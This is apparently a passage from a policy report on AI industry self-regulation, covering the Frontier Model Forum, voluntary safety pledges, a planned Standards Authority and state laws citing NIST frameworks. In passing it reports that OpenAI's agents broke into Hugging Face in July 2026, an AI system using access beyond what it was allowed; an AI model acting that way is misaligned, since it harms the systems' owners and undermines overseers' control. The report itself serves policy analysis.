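METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies with a published framework, including all six that belonged to the Forum in 2025. Of the 14 other companies that made the Seoul promise, only six (43%) had published one: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

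Selection could explain the whole gap, because the companies that qualify for the Forum are the most likely to write a framework anyway.

The publication dates are more informative. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, two months after the Forum began, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit. Microsoft, another founding member, didn't publish one until February 2025, more than 18 months after the Forum began. Amazon and Meta published theirs the same month. Naver and Magic, which were not members, had published theirs in the summer of 2024.

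Half of the Forum's members published just before the Paris summit, and Microsoft, a member, did not publish well before companies that had never joined. This suggests that the deadline set in Seoul had more effect than Forum membership, at least on when companies published.

The Forum could still have affected what the frameworks contain. Most of the 12 are similar in that they name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and commit the company to stronger safeguards if a model crosses one. But non-members' frameworks do this too, and the Seoul promise included setting thresholds. A better test of the Forum's influence would be whether a specific recommendation from a Forum report appears in members' next revisions but not in other companies'. The test would have to cover the period before some governments began to require frameworks by law, since companies might have made later changes to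 comply.

### MLCommons, the Partnership on AI and the Coalition for Secure AI

Of the other three consortia, MLCommons has the most measurable product. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation, and gives a chatbot one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons keeps the prompts for official grades secret to prevent developers from training their models on them.

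A shared benchmark has influence if enough developers use it for buyers to compare their scores. MLCommons has achieved this with MLPerf, a set of speed tests on which chip makers compete publicly. It has had less success with its safety benchmark, AILuminate. Stanford HAI's comparison showed that most leading developers publish few scores on responsible-AI benchmarks, probably because few customers choose a chatbot by its grade for harmful answers, whereas companies that buy chips want to know which is fastest. Developers may use AILuminate privately, and some may have fixed a model after a poor grade, but they have not reported doing so.

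The Partnership on AI has better evidence of uptake. In 2023 it published a framework for the responsible use of synthetic media, backed by companies including Adobe, OpenAI and TikTok. It asked supporters for case studies of how they applied the guidance. A case study names a product and a decision, so it is more informative than a logo on a membership page. However, the companies wrote about themselves and chose which cases to describe. Legislators and the press were also pressing many of them to label AI-generated images, so they would probably have introduced some kind of label without the Partnership.

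The Coalition for Secure AI is the hardest to judge because much of its material comes from its members. Google, for example, gave the coalition data from its own Secure AI Framework in 2025. Smaller firms may benefit a good deal from free security guidance that started at Google, but Google's own use of that guidance would not be evidence that the coalition had influenced it.

### Do companies keep the promises they make together?

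The best evidence comes from the promises AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, because researchers have scored them. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists the first seven companies to make them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other companies joined later. The companies made eight commitments on safety, security and trust, according to another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). One was to share information about risks, including through a forum for common standards. Five days after the first seven companies made their commitments, four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum, so government pressure may partly explain why the Forum exists.

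The 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang and colleagues scored each company's publicly disclosed conduct against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score was 17%, and most companies got zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards.

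The rubric covered only public information, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their security, so the low score doesn't mean that most of them left their weights unprotected. But they could have had an outside firm check their security and published only its conclusion. Without something like that, outsiders can't tell whether the companies kept the promise.

The wording of the commitments made them hard to enforce even informally. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says that commitments mentioning particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The frontier could mean the models of July 2023, in which case these commitments cover practically every leading model released since, or it could move forward with each release, in which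 case they exclude any model slightly behind the best one. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

The Seoul promise is easier to check, since a company either published a framework or didn't. By METR's count, eight of the 20 companies had not. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the quality of the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

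The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, to say which capabilities would make them pause development, or to look systematically for risks nobody had yet identified. These scores apply to documents, and a developer may do more or less than it writes down. The standard was also demanding, because AI developers lack the decades of accident data that an airline or a nuclear operator can use to set a numerical limit.

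A company that combined the best practices already public in the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Half of those frameworks came from Forum members, and identifying best practices is one of the Forum's three mandates. If members had reliably adopted the best practices they could find, the top score should have been well above the actual 35%.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry, is the standard example of failed self-regulation. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The industry's main US trade association later adopted safety and pollution codes and required its members to commit to them. At the time, it relied mostly on members to report their own progress and did not expel companies that fell short.

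*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with chemical companies that had not joined, using 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which US factories must report their emissions. It weighted emissions by toxicity and adjusted for each factory's size and line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

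They attribute this to opportunism. Cutting pollution costs money, but membership improves a company's reputation about as much whether or not it makes those cuts. Without a penalty for free riders, the programme can even attract companies with poor records, because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. Responsible Care's members did tend to be heavier polluters, the reverse of the selection problem in which companies that already perform well are more likely to join.

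The incentives are similar in AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, politicians and the public worried about AI developers in general, so every developer stood to gain from looking responsible. A developer that signs a joint promise but skips the demanding parts still gets some of that benefit.

There are also reasons to expect the Forum to do better than Responsible Care did. The Forum had six members in 2025, while the chemical association had well over a hundred, and a small group can watch its members more closely. Engineers move between the leading AI companies and know roughly what each of them does. The Forum also chooses members partly for their attention to safety, which should keep out the worst free riders.

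AI developers are also racing to release products before rivals make them obsolete, which chemical companies were not. A developer that delays a model by two months may lose its lead. King and Lenox could detect the failure in the chemical industry because the law required every factory to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. AI safety testing has no such register, so researchers would struggle to tell if the Forum's members were improving more slowly than other developers.

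The study compared companies that chose to join Responsible Care with companies that chose not to, and it covered a version of the programme without outside checks, so it doesn't prove that voluntary programmes never work. The chemical association later made outside certification compulsory for its members, which suggests that it, too, had come to see self-reporting as inadequate.

### The pledges of late 2026

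AI companies made two more sets of joint promises in late 2026. The table compares them with the earlier ones.

| Pledge | Who made it | Main content | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, then others | Eight commitments on safety, security and trust | No official body; academics scored public disclosures |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, then four more | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | No official body; outside groups counted and scored the frameworks |
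| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal safety controls, a team to monitor models, outside audits and board review | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its board |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Companies that took part in drafting; accounts differ on whether they signed | Ten broad principles | Nobody |

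The Joint Commitment came out of a September 29 meeting between President Trump and chief executives. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the commitment "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

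In December, the companies and a White House task force added deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company must form its monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

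These dates make the Joint Commitment easier to check than the 2023 promises, because in early January anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name. But a company could meet every deadline without learning anything if its auditor has barely started. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says the consequences of missing them are unknown. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems more accurate.

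The larger weakness is the accord's lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls it is checking, or limit the audit to risks the developer already manages well. Two companies could then meet the same commitment with audits of very different value. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she benefits from stricter rules on who may do them, but her objection is correct. Financial audits are useful largely because outsiders set the rules for them.

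Londono (2026) takes a more favorable view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono considers the accord in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves questions open. One argument for that view is that the commitment makes particular people inside each company responsible for safety. A board committee that has read an auditor's warning can't later claim ignorance, and its members may worry about lawsuits. That could change a company's behavior even without a regulator, but only if the auditor is free to write the warning.

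The Dumfries House Principles require much less. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks and published the ten principles on December 4. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists them all. One is that "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", and another is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Each comes with practical implications. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about their health, education or legal rights.

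It isn't clear who has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation drafted the principles, and its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions participants from those companies and Amazon but no signatories. A company could truthfully say it took part in the talks but never agreed to be bound. The Foundation states that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

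Nobody checks whether companies follow the principles or penalizes those that don't, so the principles are unlikely to change a product soon. Thesis9 suggests that campaigners and journalists could quote them against a company that, for instance, removed every way to appeal to a human. That is plausible, but the wording is so general that a company could usually defend itself. Eight companies didn't keep their promise to publish a framework by February 2025, even though that promise was far easier to hold them to.

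### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a more ambitious body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers.

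FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from law. US brokerage firms that deal with the public generally must belong to it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals. Because membership is compulsory, a firm can't escape the rules by leaving. The SEC's supervision makes it harder for members to write rules that suit themselves or keep out competitors.

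Membership of the planned Authority would not be compulsory. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies meant to set it up themselves, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that they had first wanted federal oversight, and that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

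If a member's new model failed the Authority's test, the Authority could criticise the developer or perhaps expel it, but the developer could still release the model the next day. FINRA could fine a broker in a comparable position or put it out of business. Anthropic has already turned away UK AISI without any obvious penalty, and leaving a private body should be no harder. Expulsion would hurt a developer only if large customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with developers outside the Authority.

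The most detailed account of the plan is 李's Chinese article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's reporting. It describes four main tasks that the Authority would have: supporting outside testing before release, writing rules for reporting safety incidents, turning the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and certifying independent auditors.

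Certifying auditors would fill the gap that Desai identified in the Joint Commitment, but the signatories have to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and the Authority may not exist until 2027. In that case, the first auditors will start work before anyone has set a standard for them, and a company that has chosen a friendly auditor will have a reason to argue for a standard that its auditor can meet.

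Who would have to follow the rules is also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, although the Authority could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority itself would define which models count as frontier models. A high threshold would leave out models that are nearly as dangerous and easier to misuse. Critics in the industry already worry that a low one could impose expensive tests on small competitors that had no part in writing them. Ball objects that any fixed threshold catches more and more companies as ordinary models improve. He would regulate the few leading companies as a whole instead of particular models.

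The Authority could also duplicate the tests of CAISI, the US institute now called CAISSI. Some people in the working group believe that CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want to add tests to its programme, but the group has not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. A private tester with more money could run more tests, but it would lack CAISI's access to classified information and would be examining the companies that created it.

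Ball's own proposal would give private bodies some power over developers without making membership compulsory. The government would authorise and supervise several of these bodies, and a developer could choose whether to submit to one. A developer that met the body's standards would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, which it would risk losing if it left. The scheme would need a new law, and developers might bargain for generous protection in return for meeting weak standards. Even so, it addresses the free-rider problem, which the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far does not.

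By the first week of December 2026, the three companies had not announced a launch. In September the working group was still discussing candidates for the top posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Some of the candidates had not been approached. The Authority is therefore still a plan, and nobody can credit it with influencing what developers do.

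### What the new bodies imply about the Forum

On one reading of these events, the Forum has failed. Its job was to identify best practices and support standards for frontier models. Three years later, three of its four founders want another organisation to write standards, and they have signed a White House accord promising outside checks on their safety controls. In 2023 they had already promised outside testing of their models. Much of this would have been unnecessary if the Forum had produced standards that its members followed. Someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

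Alternatively, the Forum may have made it much easier for competitors to agree on common rules, because they had already spent three years writing joint reports and building a channel for sensitive information. The Forum was never meant to certify auditors or punish its members, so it would be unfair to blame it for not doing so. The Authority's first standards may even come from the Forum's reports. If they do, and members then change their tests to comply, the Forum will deserve part of the credit.

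The first reading fits the public evidence better. The companies moved quickly only after the Hugging Face break-in, and they had wanted the government to take part. 李 reported that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would intervene further. An effort to create a public-private regulator had already stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Within days of that report, Meta and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment, which suggests that its terms were mild enough to be acceptable to companies that had resisted a stronger regulator.

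Membership of the Forum doesn't explain who signed, either. Nvidia and xAI signed but were not on its 2025 membership list, while Amazon and Microsoft were on the list but did not sign. The second reading would be more convincing if the Authority adopted a practice the Forum had recommended and a member then changed its tests or delayed a model to comply.

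## How far do laws rely on these bodies?

NIST, the consortia and most of the institutes can't enforce what they publish, but a legislature can attach legal consequences to it. So far, few legislatures have done this in a way that would change the result of a case. The strongest reference to NIST now in force is a defence in Texas law that covers a narrow set of violations. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 relied on NIST more heavily, but in May 2026 the state replaced that act with one that doesn't mention NIST.

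Legal references to these bodies vary widely in strength. The scale below grades them by what they change for a firm. It is this report's own, and no court or legislature uses it.

1. **Bare mention**: the law names a document or body, and nothing follows from that.
2. **Duty to consider**: a firm must take the document into account, or explain how it does so, but may depart from it.
3. **Evidence of reasonable care**, or of compliance with another duty: following the document helps a firm in a dispute, but the firm can still lose.
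4. **Safe harbour**: following the document protects the firm, wholly or partly, if it also meets the law's other conditions.
5. **Requirement**: a firm or agency must follow the document.

| Law or rule | What it relies on | Operative words | Grade | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (2024), duty on firms that use AI | AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | A risk programme must be "reasonable considering" them | 2, duty to consider | Replacement takes effect January 1, 2027 |
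| Colorado AI Act (2024), defence | AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 together, or an equivalent | "otherwise in compliance with" | 4, safe harbour | As above |
| Colorado's replacement act (2026) | No framework | None | No reference | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | "substantially complies" | 4, safe harbour | In force since January 1, 2026 |
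| California SB 53 (2025) | Standards and practices that it doesn't name | "industry-consensus best practices" | 2, duty to consider | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as California | Closely follows California's | 2, duty to consider | Signed and amended; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023), on agencies' own use of AI | Selected practices from the AI RMF | "derived from" | 5, requirement, for those practices only | Revoked in January 2025 |
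| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 (2025), on the same subject | The memorandum's own list of practices | "minimum risk management practices" | 1 at most for the AI RMF | Issued in April 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | The code itself, which the EU AI Office helped to produce | Providers "may rely on codes of practice" | 3, evidence of compliance | Published; the AI Act set August 2026 for enforcement |

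### What remains of Colorado's AI Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions on matters such as loans, jobs and housing. A firm using one needed a programme for managing the risk of discrimination. The programme had to be reasonable given the firm's size, the sensitivity of its data, and the guidance in the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. A firm that met this and its other duties was presumed to have taken reasonable care, so following the AI RMF could indirectly help it in a dispute.

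The act also gave firms a defence against the attorney general, the only official who could enforce it. A firm could escape liability if it could prove that it had found and fixed a violation itself and otherwise complied with both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. The defence did not apply to lawsuits under other laws, so a rejected job applicant could still have sued for discrimination.

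The AI RMF was poorly suited to this use because it has no minimum requirements that a firm could fail. The attorney general had the power to define compliance by writing rules for the defence. Many banks would not have needed the defence, because the act treated a bank as compliant if its regulator already examined it under AI rules at least as strict as the act's.

The act was due to take effect in February 2026. An August 2025 law moved the date to June 30, 2026, according to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024, later updated). A federal court then temporarily barred enforcement on April 27, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phillip Weiser also confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer.

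By then a working group that Governor Jared Polis had created in October 2025 had written a replacement. The legislature adopted it nearly verbatim, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support. Polis signed it on May 14, 2026.

The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not require firms to run a risk programme, and it names neither NIST nor any other source of risk guidance. From January 1, 2027, firms must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, firms have 30 days to explain the system's role. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, to the extent commercially reasonable. The 2024 text appears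 to remain on the statute book until the new act takes effect, and a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

NIST lost its place in Colorado law because the duty it was tied to was removed. A safe harbour helps only a firm that might otherwise be liable, and a duty to consider a framework makes sense only if the firm has to run a programme. NIST's standing in state law therefore depends on whether states are willing to regulate AI risks, which NIST doesn't control.

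The 2024 act may still have changed what some firms did. For two years, companies with customers in Colorado had a good reason to start following the AI RMF, and some of the use that surveys found in 2025 may have come from companies preparing for the act. That use would be due to both Colorado's law and NIST's framework. But because the deadline kept moving, these companies may have done little more than map their existing procedures to the framework.

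### A safe harbour step by step

The clearest working example is Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*), which forbids a short list of AI uses, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Its effective date in the state's official code is January 1, 2026 (Texas Legislature (2025)).

Suppose a company in Dallas sells software for sorting job applications. One of its product managers secretly adds a filter that rejects everyone over 55. The company discovers the filter eight months later in an internal review.

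The case would probably begin with a complaint submitted through the attorney general's website. The attorney general could then demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. If the description showed a violation, the attorney general would have to notify the company in writing and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general could not sue over that violation if, within the 60 days, the company removed the filter, documented the repair and changed its policies to prevent a repeat. This protection does not depend on NIST, and most companies would presumably try it first.

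If the company missed the deadline, or if the attorney general thought the violation could not be cured, the case could go to court, where the company could use the defence that mentions NIST. It would have to show that it discovered the violation through an internal review and that it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for AI risk. The attorney general would judge this first, when deciding whether to sue, but the court would make the final decision.

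The act doesn't define substantial compliance. NIST's generative AI profile suggests more than 200 actions, and a court would have to decide whether a company that had carried out 120 of them had done enough. A simple filter for job applications isn't generative AI, so a company using one would do better to rely on the AI RMF itself or on ISO/IEC 42001. An ISO certificate would be the easiest evidence to show a judge because it comes from an outside auditor.

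The company might not need a framework at all, because the act also protects a defendant that discovers a violation through feedback, through testing or by following a state agency's guidelines. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* reads the NIST condition as applying only to discovery by internal review. On that reading, a company whose engineers found the filter while testing the software would be protected even if it had not followed the NIST framework, so its lawyers would have good reason to describe an internal review as a test.

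If the defence failed, the company would owe between $80,000 and $200,000 for a violation the court considered incurable, or between $10,000 and $12,000 for a curable one. A continuing violation costs between $2,000 and $40,000 a day, so leaving the filter in place for 30 more days could cost from $60,000 to $1.2 million. Penalties of this size would matter to a small software company, but a large one might spend more on carrying out NIST's profile.

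The defence is also less useful than it looks because the main prohibitions depend on intent. Under the Texas act, a difference in results between groups does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. The bank with the 14-point gap in loan approvals would probably not need the defence, and the act treats federally insured banks as compliant with its discrimination rule if they obey banking law. An internal review seldom reveals an intent the company did not already know about, which is why the example needs a manager acting in secret.

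No firm is publicly known to have relied on the defence. The law has been in force for less than a year, and any dispute that ends within the 60 days would leave no court ruling. The attorney general could help by publishing how many notices the office sends and how many companies cite a framework in reply.

The Texas act does give NIST some power by referring to the "most recent version" of the profile. NIST can therefore change what a company has to show without any vote in Texas. Colorado's 2024 act also referred to the latest version of the AI RMF.

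### How "industry-consensus best practices" could bind a developer

California and New York regulate frontier developers, but neither state directs them to a particular standard. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The requirement applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations by developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank.

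A consortium's advice could gain legal force under this wording. Suppose the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers repeat their tests for dangerous capabilities after every major upgrade, and a developer promises in its published framework to follow the recommendation. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so if this one later skips a test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The promise makes the Forum's voluntary recommendation enforceable against that developer, even though the law doesn't mention the Forum.

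The same recommendation might matter in a private lawsuit. In negligence cases, US courts accept common industry practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but they don't have to treat it as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their boats had no working radios, even though most of the industry did without them.

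SB 53 still gets only the second grade, because a developer has to describe its approach to best practices but can choose which ones to promise. The companies the law regulates also largely decide the industry consensus. If two leading developers object to a costly test, the others can't easily call it a consensus practice, and a Forum report that omits the test could help developers justify skipping it. The law's reference to industry consensus will have more effect if regulators also count the views of independent evaluators and academics as part of that consensus.

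The first version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to hire outside evaluators, but the legislature removed this requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, so a developer could comply without letting CAISI or any other institute test a model. Illinois has since approved a law, S.B. 315, that requires outside evaluation.

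These laws draw more on earlier voluntary promises than their wording suggests. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including the state bills, the EU code, companies' Seoul promises and a proposal by Anthropic. Four measures appeared repeatedly: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. California has now turned the Seoul promise to publish a framework into a legal duty for the largest developers, a connection that a count of legal citations would not show.

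It is much harder to say who influenced whom. CSIS attributes the similarity to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, then chaired a working group for the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another group for the code and helped write a report that California's governor commissioned. Because so many of the same people worked on these texts, similar wording in two of them is weak evidence that one body's document led to the other.

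### US agencies and the EU code

The AI RMF came closest to being a requirement in the US government's rules for its own agencies. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, to set minimum practices for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The order listed practices "derived from" the AI RMF and from a White House document on AI and civil rights. They included monitoring systems in use and giving people a remedy for harmful decisions. Agencies had to follow these particular practices where appropriate, not the whole framework.

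President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued that April, still requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and ensure that humans can oversee it. NIST recommends all of these precautions, but this is weak evidence of its influence because any competent list would include testing and monitoring. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework had a much stronger position because agencies were ordered in 2017 to use it.

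An agency can also make the AI RMF binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. A clause that names particular tests would be far easier to enforce than one that only asks the supplier to follow the framework.

The EU relies more heavily on one of these bodies, the AI Office. The AI Act gives providers of the most capable models four broadly worded duties, which are to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from attack. The code of practice, which the AI Office helped to produce, supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act lets providers rely on it to demonstrate compliance until official European standards are ready. Providers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The AI Office also judges whether providers have met their duties, which makes the code harder to ignore than anything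 NIST publishes.

The code also goes further than California or New York on outside testing. According to CSIS, it requires an outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the provider can't find suitable experts. Industry representatives objected that this went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The second exception could become a large loophole if providers decide which experts are suitable.

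The EU also has more practice than the American states at leaving the technical detail of laws to standards. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed to its decades-old system for doing this, which other governments imitate less formally. The code's effect on developers is less certain. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found the code aligned closely with frameworks that companies had already published, so for those companies it may mainly prevent backsliding.

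### Does a citation show influence?

Legislators might cite NIST because its guidance persuaded them, because it saved them from writing their own, or because companies asked them to. The statute would read the same in each case, so determining the reason requires drafts and lobbying records, and Colorado has the best public record of these.

The final text of the Colorado bill relied less on NIST alone than the first version did. Under the first version, from April 10, 2024, a firm could have met the framework part of the defence by following the AI RMF alone. By the time the bill passed in May, legislators had added ISO/IEC 42001, required firms to comply with both, and specified that any substitute must be at least as strict as the act. One possible reason for the change is that auditors can certify a firm to the ISO standard but not to the AI RMF, although the drafts include no explanation.

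The lobbying records don't show who suggested including NIST in the bill. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page that tracks the bill, lists the lobbyists who registered on it. On April 19, lobbyists for the security company ADT registered to seek amendments, and the American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch followed on April 24. NIST was already in the text by then. Companies could still have spoken to the sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, before he introduced the bill, and the register gives each client's position but not the wording it wanted.

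BSA, a trade association for business software companies, later proposed changes in a marked-up copy of the act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which is on the legislature's website. It proposed narrower definitions of a developer, a high-risk system and a consequential decision, all of which would have reduced its members' obligations, but it left the duty to consider the AI RMF unchanged. The companies were evidently comfortable with that duty, perhaps because many of them already used the framework, though this doesn't show that they had asked for it.

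The insurance industry's part in the same bill is well documented. Hall & Evans' *2024 End of Session Report CO Property Casualty Insurance*, written by a firm that lobbied for insurers, reports that it and others "succeeded in exempting most of the insurance industry". Lobbyists have an interest in claiming victories, but the enacted text does contain the exemption. Nobody has published an equivalent record for the NIST reference. The exemption also reduced NIST's reach, because insurers that qualified did not have to consider the AI RMF under the act.

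Colorado's act most likely refers to the AI RMF because it was convenient. The framework was free, came from a federal agency and was less than 15 months old when Rodriguez introduced the bill. Without it, he could have named the ISO standard or written out the requirements, as the bill already did for impact assessments. Colorado would probably have passed a similar act with slightly more drafting work. NIST had a small influence on the act, mostly by giving legislators a respectable framework to cite.

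Companies have had a larger effect on these laws by opposing particular duties. After industry opposition, the New York bill lost its requirement for outside evaluators. That removal changed developers' duties far more than a reference to NIST would have.

### The three federal proposals

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by December 4, 2026, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. These powers would give government testing much more force than it has under CAISSI's voluntary agreements or Executive Order 14409.

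The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave the most room for existing standards, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers could keep using their own frameworks and whatever NIST or a consortium recommends, but a regulator could block a model it considered dangerous. A consortium's recommendations might then matter more than they do today, since developers would want to show the regulator that they had followed accepted practice.

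Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. This would increase government testers' influence the most, because developers could not skip their review the way Anthropic skipped UK AISI's in September. The regulator would also need a new standard for deciding which models to approve, because NIST's documents don't set one.

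The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch a model during development instead of waiting for the developer to hand it over, so developers would have less control over access and timing. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

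The same draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a developer could defend itself by showing it had taken reasonable care, industry standards would become important evidence in court. If it were liable regardless of the care it took, following a standard would help only by preventing the harm.

Any of these proposals would give industry less control than the Joint Commitment, under which each company hires its own auditor. None would override stronger state laws, so the duties in California and New York could continue alongside a federal regulator. The new regulator could take over CAISI's testers and agreements. If it built a separate staff instead, the institute could lose most of its purpose.

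## How far does their influence cross borders?

British and American bodies have clearly influenced how other governments organise AI testing and which methods they use. Other countries set up similar institutes, joined a shared testing network and matched their own guidelines to the AI RMF. Examples of developers changing a model as a result are much harder to find. China has its own institutes and safety pledges but is outside the network.

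### Which countries copied the institutes?

In 2024 IAPS counted five other jurisdictions that had followed Britain and the United States in creating a safety institute or a similar body. Japan's is the closest copy, with much the same remit. It dates from February 2024, three months after the British and American announcements.

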